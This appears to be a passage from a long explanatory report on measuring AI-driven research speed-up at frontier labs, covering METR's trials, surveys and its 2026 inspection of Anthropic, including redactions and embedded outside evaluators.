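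Under these assumptions, code and researchers' other work cannot be perfect complements. If they were, researchers would have no use for more than twice the code, because they could only double their other work even if code took no time. Kwa also considers very low elasticities implausible, because Anthropic's researchers would have to spend almost none of their time coding.

The assumption that all lines are equally valuable is harder to defend. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Data from ten developers in a METR trial in early 2025 suggest that AI made their code between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold, which gives an uplift of between 1.8 and 2.1.

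Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. Output rose from 2.5 times its old level to 8 times after AI was already writing most of the code, and he has heard that the newer models aren't much wordier. But researchers may be producing code they barely need. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things like a diagram of all the task dependencies in a project, which nobody would have programmed by hand.

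Nate Rush, another METR researcher, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6. Other readers objected that much of the new code may be for Anthropic's products. Kwa accepts that if the gains are mostly outside research, research has accelerated less.

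His own central estimate is that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5. This is plausible, but the claim that the uplift exceeds 2 is less certain than the table's narrow range suggests, because that range accounts only for uncertainty about substitution. Anthropic could test the other assumptions by measuring how its researchers spend their time and how much of their code they use.

Kwa cites a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt for estimating the research speed of a whole lab from researcher uplift. Under this rule, research speed grows as uplift to the power of 0.55 if compute stays the same. An uplift of 2.5 would then make research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require an uplift of 3.5.

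### Whether agents are improving at real research

Naam's view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* is much less dramatic, and is based on OpenAI's success rates. He found that OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. For January to July 2026 as a whole, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the figure for July alone was similar. By contrast, he estimated that on METR's benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have the same success rate on tasks of about four hours, which is 16 times as long.

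Naam reached a similar conclusion from the November data. He put the horizon at 16 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and found that it had grown far more slowly since June than popular forecasts implied. He estimated that the benchmark by then overstated what agents could do at OpenAI by a factor of 33.

Part of this gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster on every task, the 16-fold gap would shrink to 1.6-fold and the 33-fold gap to 3.3-fold. The remaining difference is plausible, since real research has vaguer instructions than a benchmark.

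The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. Naam's measure could still show little change if agents improved a lot on long tasks but kept failing some short ones. At a 50% success rate, the October figures imply a horizon of perhaps two hours, and the March figures a much shorter one. Naam's measure misses most of that improvement.

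Much of the wider debate relies on other evidence. The Noahpinion article *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's case with METR's findings at Anthropic and an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went within a few years from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems.

Naam's high standard makes sense for research without people. If a project has 20 steps and an agent completes each one correctly 80% of the time, it completes the whole project without an error about 1% of the time. A researcher who checks each step and restarts the failures can finish the same project in an average of about 25 steps, including retries. OpenAI's data are therefore good evidence that its agents couldn't yet run long research projects alone, but the data are also consistent with a large uplift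 for the people who supervise the agents.

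## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up researchers

Kwa had to make assumptions about how Anthropic's researchers spend their time, because code counts don't show what the same people would have achieved without AI. A randomized trial directly measures the difference AI makes. The experimenter randomly chooses which tasks people may use AI for, forbids it for the rest, and compares how long the tasks take. Random assignment should make the two groups of tasks about equally difficult.

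### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial of this kind, but the AI tools it tested, from February to June 2025, are now long out of date. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had an average of five years' experience with. They chose the tasks themselves before learning which ones they could use AI for.

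Tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. At those rates, a task that takes ten hours without AI would take almost twelve with it, and the developer would think it had taken eight.

The slowdown is poor evidence about current models. Even in 2025 it applied to people working on code they already knew thoroughly, where an assistant probably helps less. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more today, because many newer figures come from asking people how much AI helps them. METR (2026) knew of no other study that had measured the same people's gains by both experiment and self-report.

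### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It brought back 10 of the original developers and recruited 47 others, many from smaller or younger projects, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time a task took when developers could use AI:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
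|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning 10, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New 47, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR itself considers the results unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing from the study.

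Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. Leaving out these tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts four of them to two hours but doesn't help with the other six. AI would reduce the total from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the experimenter will measure no saving.

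Some developers also abandoned tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on something else, which made it hard to report how long either had taken. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away too, although METR thinks people stayed away mainly because of rising expectations of AI.

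METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates were likely too low. It called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The trial does show that this design works less well as AI improves, because developers give up more by working without it.

### Comparing two models instead

METR listed several alternatives, including shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which each person uses AI for all tasks or for none. These trials prevent people from holding back particular tasks, but give them an even stronger reason to refuse to take part. They also need more participants to detect the same effect.

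METR later tested another of the alternatives, a fixed task. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants an AI model and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). Participants using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

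Participants in this design can't hold back tasks, and nobody has to give up AI. But without a comparison group that works without AI, the experiment can't measure the total speedup. Fable 5 would make people 1.8 times as fast as they would be without AI if Opus 4.6 made no difference, and 2.7 times as fast if Opus 4.6 already made them 1.5 times as fast.

The recorded time also included only active human work, so an agent could run for hours without adding to it. Speeding up a script has a clear, checkable goal, and the gain from AI may be much smaller for work without one, such as choosing experiments or interpreting confusing results. Because the pilot covered only one task, it is better evidence that the method works than of how much AI speeds up research in general.

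### What 349 technical workers reported

Surveys cost far less than trials. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. Half of them regularly used Claude Code.

METR wanted to know how much more valuable people's work had become, which can differ from how much faster they do it. In its example, someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the person appears to be 3.9 times as fast. If the website is worth no more than what the person could otherwise have done in those four hours, the value of the week's work hasn't increased.

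The survey therefore included three questions about value. One asked how many months people would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked what fraction of their work's value they could have produced without AI. The median answers implied that AI had multiplied the value of people's work by 1.4 to 2. When METR asked about speed, the median answer was 3x.

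Respondents' median estimate of the gain in value was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x. The 2025 figure is close to the estimate from developers in METR's first trial, who believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. Those developers were wrong, so agreement between surveys doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

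METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident both had overstated the gain. A third person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected the gain was in quantity rather than value.

METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or the trial may have made them too pessimistic. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR leaned weakly towards the first explanation.

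As a check on their other answers, respondents also said how much pay they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median was 29% of that month's salary, which is roughly consistent with a large benefit. METR considered this weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the value of their employees' work. The choice was also hypothetical, so respondents didn't actually give up any pay.

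METR found many participants through GitHub, university directories and its own contacts, so the sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and people with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer a long questionnaire. The results are useful for comparing answers about value with answers about speed, but they can't establish the average gain among technical workers, let alone those at a frontier lab.

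### From fourfold to twelvefold at Anthropic

Anthropic's employees have reported much larger gains. In March 2026 the company surveyed 130 of them about Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not yet announced. According to The Decoder, the median estimate was that the model increased their output fourfold, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

By autumn, informal polls on the company's Slack had produced a figure of about twelvefold for staff using its most capable internal model. The Indian Express describes this as an average and double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae describes it as the upper end of the answers, and adds that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering.

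| Respondents | Date | Subject | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 349 technical workers | March 2026 | Value of their work | 1.4x to 2x |
| The same people | March 2026 | Speed | 3x |
| Anthropic, 130 staff with Mythos Preview | March 2026 | Output | 4x |
| Anthropic, staff with Mythos 5 | Mid-2026 | Productivity | About 6x |
| Anthropic, staff with the best internal model | Autumn 2026 | Productivity | About 12x |

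The rows do not form a single series, because in March Anthropic's staff had a better model than METR's respondents could use, and probably more practice with such tools. They also answered a different question, about "output", which could mean the amount of work, its value, or how long the same tasks would have taken by hand. METR's survey shows that asking about speed rather than value can change the answer a great deal.

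The trend in Anthropic's figures is more informative than any single figure, because some errors cancel out if the same kind of people make them each time. If staff always reported twice their real gain, an increase from sixfold to twelvefold would still mean the real gain had doubled. But people may also use better models for more low-value tasks, in which case the exaggeration would grow as models improve.

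*My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay from before the announcement of Mythos Preview, gave a much lower outside estimate. It put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x a few months later. This is one person's judgement about earlier models, so it doesn't refute the fourfold figure, but it shows how widely informed estimates can vary when nobody has measured the gain directly.

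### How an honest answer can be too high

Employees can sincerely report a twelvefold gain while their company's models improve only twice as fast, partly because AI changes what people work on. Anthropic studied its employees' use of Claude in 2025 and found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were small improvements that people said they would normally have put off. Those tasks might have taken days by hand. Someone who counts those days as time saved will report a large gain, even though nobody would have spent them on the tasks without AI.

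People may also think first of the work that AI has transformed. An engineer who used to spend most of her week writing code will notice immediately that it now takes her an hour. She may take longer to notice that the rest of her week now goes to checking results and talking to colleagues, which AI has barely changed.

An employee's gain can also be real without speeding up the company by the same factor, because experiments and training runs still take time. The rule Kwa took from Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough estimate of a whole lab's research speedup by raising researcher uplift to the power of 0.55. A true twelvefold uplift should therefore make research about 3.9 times as fast, but METR found that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

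A delay could explain some of the difference, since the models that METR assessed were developed partly with older tools. But under the rule, the sixfold gain that staff reported with Mythos 5 would still imply research 2.7 times as fast. Either the employees overstated their gains or the rule overestimates how much such gains speed up research, and quite possibly both.

The polls still support the claim that AI helps Anthropic's researchers a lot, but they are much too imprecise to show whether the researchers work three times or twelve times as fast as they would without it. thezvi quotes METR's view that the surveys and interviews are "challenging to interpret" but consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

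METR advises labs to ask about value instead of speed, to survey enough people, and to ask managers or staff who study productivity, since they may judge other people's gains more soberly than those people judge their own. METR also criticized the small sample and the wording of an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report.

### Records of finished work

Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by studying what people produce. Epoch AI examined the public repository for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to which OpenAI engineers and others contribute code. For each accepted change, Epoch asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it alone and without AI. By these estimates, one person's output for a single day would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours in a small but growing share of cases.

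No engineer can do more than 24 hours of work in a day by hand, so if the estimates are right, AI must be contributing a lot on those days. Like self-reported speed, the measure can overstate the value of the work, because a change may take a long time to reproduce even if it isn't worth much. The repository also contains code for a product, so the estimates are indirect evidence about research.

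A July 2026 study by He and colleagues examined output per developer at a firm that required its developers to use AI. Because developers could not choose whether to use it, the data include sceptics as well as enthusiasts, which METR's second trial could not guarantee. But if the rule applied to everyone at once, there was no group working without AI for comparison, and a rise in output after the rule could also have come from new staff or a different mix of projects.

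### Why a trial inside a lab is difficult

The most useful experiment would take place inside a frontier lab, with its own researchers and its best unreleased models. Refusals to work without AI would probably be a bigger problem there than among METR's open-source developers, because lab staff rely so heavily on AI. The lab would also have to accept slower work from the group without AI, and this loss would grow every year as models improve.

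It would also be hard to keep the two groups separate. A researcher barred from using AI would still run code that Claude wrote for a colleague and benefit from the colleague's faster experiments, so the comparison would understate the effect of AI. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals would reduce this problem, but a lab has few teams, and they do very different work.

AI has also changed which tasks researchers take on. If experimenters let researchers choose tasks as they do now, the list will include projects that nobody would attempt without AI, but a list from before AI would leave out work that AI has made worthwhile. Neither list gives the one correct answer, so the experimenters would have to decide in advance which question they want to answer.

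A lab could avoid some of these difficulties by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others. Everyone would keep their existing AI tools, and the delay would disrupt the lab's work less than a ban. Like METR's fixed-task pilot, this would measure the gain from one model to the next. METR has also suggested improving its survey by actually taking AI tools away from randomly chosen respondents for a month, to see what they really demand in return for losing access.

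Outsiders need the lab's permission to run either experiment, because the lab controls the unreleased models and the researchers' working conditions. Even then, a month-long trial would measure only how much individuals or teams gain. To find out whether the whole lab is moving faster, outsiders would also need its records of past models, computing power and research results.

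## An outside inspection of Anthropic's research in 2026

METR saw many of these records between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when Anthropic let it study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR described its access as unprecedented. But Anthropic removed most of the best evidence before METR published its findings on 5 November, so readers can check some of the conclusions and must take the others largely on trust.

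### What METR asked for and received

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent a further speed-up. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

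Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that comes to about 28 weeks of one person's work. The team held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of subjects, but the agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive ones.

Anthropic redacted METR's detailed description of the data it had supplied. A summary remains, which thezvi reproduces:

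| Question | Data that Anthropic supplied |
|---|---|
| Are the models improving faster? | Benchmark and AECI scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks, model answers and what the agents spent on each task |
| What else could explain it? | Training compute, headcount, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, and which staff were behind which advances |
| How much does AI help? | Surveys of staff by team, code output, spending on agents, and internal documents about research that AI did on its own |

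Outsiders can estimate a few of these things, such as total compute, but have no substitute for most of them. For example, METR could use the headcount records to check whether Anthropic had simply hired more researchers, and the sample tasks to see what a model had to do to earn a higher score.

Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests because it considered the information too sensitive. METR also depended heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believed the two knew as much about measuring research acceleration as anyone at the company, but if they had overlooked something, METR might not have found it. METR described its pipeline of information as "relatively narrow", according to The Indian Express.

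### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. METR estimated that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval extends much further above 1.9 than below it, as often happens when dividing one uncertain number by another. Suppose the recent rate is exactly 19 points a year, but the earlier rate could be anything from 7 to 13. If the earlier rate is 10, the ratio is 1.9. At 7 the ratio rises by 0.8 to 2.7, while at 13 it falls by only 0.4 to 1.5.

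A 95% interval also leaves out uncertainty about which method to use. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The table converts these ratios and METR's overall judgement, which also draws on other evidence, into months of progress at the earlier pace.

| Estimate | Ratio to the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress made in one year |
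|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| Ends of the 95% interval | 1.5 and 2.8 | 18 and 34 |
| Lowest and highest under other choices | 1.1 and 2.9 | 13 and 35 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 24 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 and 3 | 16 and 36 |

An acceleration of 1.1 would have given Anthropic only one extra month of progress in a year, while 2.9 would have given it almost three years of progress in the same time. The lowest figure is a reason for caution, but it comes from one end of a range of methods, and METR estimated a much higher acceleration in its main analysis.

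The ratio depends on where the analyst puts the break between the two periods. In Anthropic's figures from April 2026, moving the break by one model more than doubled the ratio. The analyst also has to date every model the same way. Unreleased models have no release date, so dating them by the end of training while dating older models by release would make recent progress look too fast.

METR had a big advantage over the people who argued about Claude Mythos Preview in April, because it could see what came next. In April, one model accounted for most of the apparent acceleration, and a single model can't show whether such a jump is the start of a trend. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* converted that model's jump on Anthropic's index into 2.86 doublings of its time horizon in two months. Starting from 12 hours, this gave a horizon of 87 hours, more than twice Benjamin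 Todd's extrapolation.

By November METR had scores for three later models that Anthropic hadn't released. Its estimate rose with these models included, though it should have fallen if Mythos Preview had been a lucky exception. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of at least 1.5x in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, and 1.7x in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR said its own figure was higher because it included the newest unreleased models.

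In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez uses a comparison to illustrate a doubled rate of progress. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't view photos or search the web. By late 2025, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat app. METR estimates that Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks in the following year as they had in those two years. However, equal gains on an index are not necessarily equally useful in practice.

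Outsiders can't recalculate the 1.9, because most of the tests behind the AECI are internal and the newest models are unreleased. Anthropic gave METR codenames for those models, such as Model 2 and Model 3, and METR understood that the company uses different names internally. Even after Anthropic releases one of these models, outsiders may struggle to match it to a point on METR's chart.

### Why the figure is lower for the whole industry

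The figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests that progress across the industry sped up much less than progress at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two interpretations of this gap.

One possibility is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. METR would then have divided the recent rate by too small a number, making the ratio too high. With a recent rate of 19 points a year, the ratio is 1.9 if the earlier rate was 10, but 1.4 if it was 13.6.

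The other reading is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. A developer can train a model heavily on the kinds of tasks that appear in tests, which raises its scores more than its ability to do other work. If other developers did this a lot in 2024 and 2025, the industry's earlier progress would look faster than it was, and its later acceleration would look smaller than it was. Anthropic's record would then be the better guide to how much progress had sped up.

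Public scores give some support to the idea of a low starting rate. On Epoch's index, the score of Anthropic's best released model rose 11 points a year from February to November 2025, while the industry gained about 14. Anthropic's rate then rose to between 17 and 23 points a year, depending on which later model ends the calculation. That is 1.5 to 2.1 times Anthropic's own earlier rate, or 1.2 to 1.6 times the industry's. Changing the baseline is therefore enough to reproduce both of METR's figures from public data, though the match is only approximate because the earlier period here is much shorter than METR's.

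Anthropic's own earlier rate is the right baseline for judging whether the company's research has sped up. The industry's rate is better for judging whether the most capable models anywhere are improving faster than before, which is closer to what a government would need to know. A lab that starts out behind can improve quickly without advancing the frontier, by copying what others have already worked out.

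### From a measurement to a judgement

METR mainly concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. This is close to the AECI result, but METR describes it as a subjective conclusion that also draws on the interviews, the other internal data and the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. METR was less sure what the speed-up meant for vaguer work.

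In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press article carried by NewsBreak, Chan and Huamani (2026) mention disagreement and uncertainty within the METR team, although most of the staff on the project came to think that the rate of progress had roughly doubled. METR had initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends so much on compute. Other inputs to research would have had to grow remarkably fast to overcome both obstacles.

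uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment's opening, includes METR's list of reasons why the estimate might be wrong. It could be too high because the AECI concentrates on checkable tasks, because Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, or because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, because AI was taking over more research tasks, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

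The worry about checkable tasks seems the most serious of these. Agents can practise such tasks millions of times during training, because a computer can grade each attempt. Models might therefore have improved twice as fast at programming and much less at deciding which research is worth doing. But a lab that can suddenly write and test code far better has gained something important for its research, even if nothing else has improved.

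### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speedup. The company used more compute every year, but growth at a steady rate can't explain why capability scores began to rise faster. Scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time a developer multiplies its training compute by the same factor. If a fourfold increase adds 6 points, a lab that quadruples its compute every year gains 6 points a year from it, both before and after October 2025.

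METR's finding counts against one of Todd's explanations for Mythos Preview, that an unusually large training run gave Anthropic a one-off boost. Such a run may have contributed to that model's score, but METR's result makes it a poor explanation for the whole year. The published finding covers only training compute, so it doesn't rule out a speedup from giving researchers more chips for experiments.

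Anthropic might also have hired many more researchers, acquired much better data or made a major discovery. Rodriguez says these could have started the acceleration but don't explain why it lasted. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

The timing fits this. The scores began to rise faster around October 2025, but by Anthropic's own index, Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026. Code output per person also grew most in 2026. AI was doing far more by October 2026 than in late 2025, when it could have helped in other ways but probably not enough to double the pace of research.

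METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by then. That is a share of the increase in speed, not of the research itself. If Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have reached only 1.2 times its old pace without AI (or about 1.15 times, if the contributions multiply rather than add). AI would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

Thomas Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift, based on Anthropic's published code counts, implies the same figure. The agreement is encouraging because the two calculations start from different evidence. But both are rough, and Kwa also works at METR, so they are less independent than estimates from separate organisations would be.

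The 80% figure is much less well supported than the 1.9 figure. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, and the company redacted most of METR's reasoning about it. Readers can still see how much staff thought AI helped them, but the informal polls behind the twelvefold figure can't support a precise estimate.

Anthropic staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them. KSL quotes METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described promising early results, which they called "signs of life". AI's limited autonomy is consistent with OpenAI's data, in which agents often failed at longer research tasks unless a person stepped in.

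### The search for bottlenecks

A doubled pace is more worrying if it's likely to double again. METR therefore considered whether a shortage of new algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute, or data might hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence that any of these would prevent significant further progress.

This is weaker than a finding that no bottleneck exists. METR's understanding of the possible limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information, so it had little confidence in its final understanding. A small team with eleven weeks could easily miss a limit that Anthropic's own researchers had not yet run into. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether METR found plenty of spare experimental compute or just enough for a year.

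METR concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts Anthropic less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would develop its successors without people. He also quotes Todd as saying that if the trend in Anthropic's automation figures continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

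METR's data can't support such precise dates. The automation figures come from an index that can rise steeply when a model crosses a threshold between two ratings, and they covered only about six months when Todd extrapolated them. But METR's result makes the sceptical case harder to defend, because anyone who expects progress at Anthropic to slow down soon now has to name a bottleneck that METR looked for and didn't find, or explain why it will appear later.

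### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before METR published the report, Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to tell readers about the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR explains that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Anthropic didn't restrict METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, so its redactions could not have turned an alarming conclusion into a reassuring one. They did limit how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration.

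The missing evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might have read it differently from METR, which is a good reason to want them to see it. A second team with the same 100 pages might have estimated that AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, and the public cannot tell how reasonable that estimate would be.

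McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He argued that the missing details would give others a roadmap, and that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, although the company was still weighing it.

The safety argument for removing material is strong for research methods. If the full report describes a technique that lets agents run experiments much more efficiently, publishing it could help every competitor copy it. The argument is weaker for totals and averages. A more precise estimate of Anthropic's acceleration would not tell a rival how to achieve it, although a breakdown by cause might show the rival where to invest. McCandlish's two reasons, safety and commercial interest, favour removing the same material, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular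 removal.

thezvi would have liked fewer redactions, but he preferred a heavily redacted report to none. His answer to the problem is for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. This deals with much of McCandlish's objection, because lawmakers could study the evidence without publishing a roadmap. The risk of leaks would remain, and Congress would need experts who could interpret what it received.

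Other critics, according to The Indian Express, saw a contradiction in Anthropic's whole approach. The company had campaigned for safety and, in September, for a slower pace of development, while its own research moved faster towards capabilities that many consider dangerous. The criticism has merit, but it's separate from the question of redactions, because a company that was slowing down might have equally good reasons to keep its methods private.

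McCandlish also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed. This could give readers more numbers, but Anthropic would again decide which ones to include.

### METR's terms and the arrival of embedded evaluators

On 14 October 2026, about three weeks before it published the assessment, METR set out how it wanted to work with AI companies. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, allow them to publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

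The November assessment met some of these terms better than others. METR published it a week after the inspection ended and was frank about what Anthropic had withheld or removed. But METR acknowledged that it had not achieved transparency about the evidence, and that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Good disclosure of redactions helps readers see how much they are trusting an evaluator, but it can't replace the evidence.

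METR made its proposals during a dispute over who controls what outside reviewers publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a large say because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the idea in his essay of 12 September and named METR as a suitable evaluator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported it too.

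Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment.

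The terms differ considerably from those of the inspection that METR was then finishing:

| | Inspection, August to October | Embedded access, announced in October |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff | Equivalent to about 2.5 full-time | 6 |
| Main source of information | Data that Anthropic supplied, and about 15 interviews | Direct access to internal systems and staff |
| Outside METR's reach | Some sensitive topics, and a few data requests | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
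| What Anthropic may redact | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined categories |
| What METR may do about redactions | Disclose them and whether they mattered | Explain and publicly dispute them without revealing the content |

Direct access should help with the narrow pipeline that METR complained about. An evaluator with a laptop can come across a document she would not have known to request and ask the person who wrote it what it means. She can also watch the pace of research continuously, whereas the inspectors had to reconstruct most of it from records.

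The redaction rules are the most important improvement on paper, but much depends on how Anthropic applies them. CNA says METR can't see customer data, privileged material or model architecture, while UA.News says Anthropic may remove these from publications. METR could publish most of the kinds of evidence missing from the November assessment if Anthropic reads "model architecture" narrowly, but if the company applies it to anything about how it makes training more efficient, readers may see little more than before.

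METR's published work under the new terms will cover Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. That should include the speed of research, since METR considers it central to judging whether developers could lose control of their models.

Anthropic has created three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has discussed a role for Hugging Face. It said its partnerships other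 than the one with METR were at an early stage.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that big banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six people given an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's volume of documents. He would rather have the six than nobody, but wants their number to grow as the models become more capable.

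His concern about numbers is reasonable, although six people working for a year would still do about eleven times as much work as METR did in its inspection. Bank examiners also have legal powers, and a regulator decides which banks they inspect. Anthropic itself chose METR, and its commitment is voluntary, so it could presumably withdraw it.

UA.News reported in October that OpenAI had promised a similar arrangement. The METR assessment covers only Anthropic. A comparable inspection of OpenAI would show whether a second lab with similar tools had also doubled its pace, or whether part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up.

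## When the developer judges its own acceleration

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed. Rodriguez explains that METR tested this claim at the company's invitation. A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), treats it as a warning that the risks may soon grow much faster.

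Anthropic does five jobs that could be split among five organisations. It defines the threshold, gathers the data, decides whether its models have crossed the threshold, faces the consequences if they have, and controls what outsiders can read about the decision.

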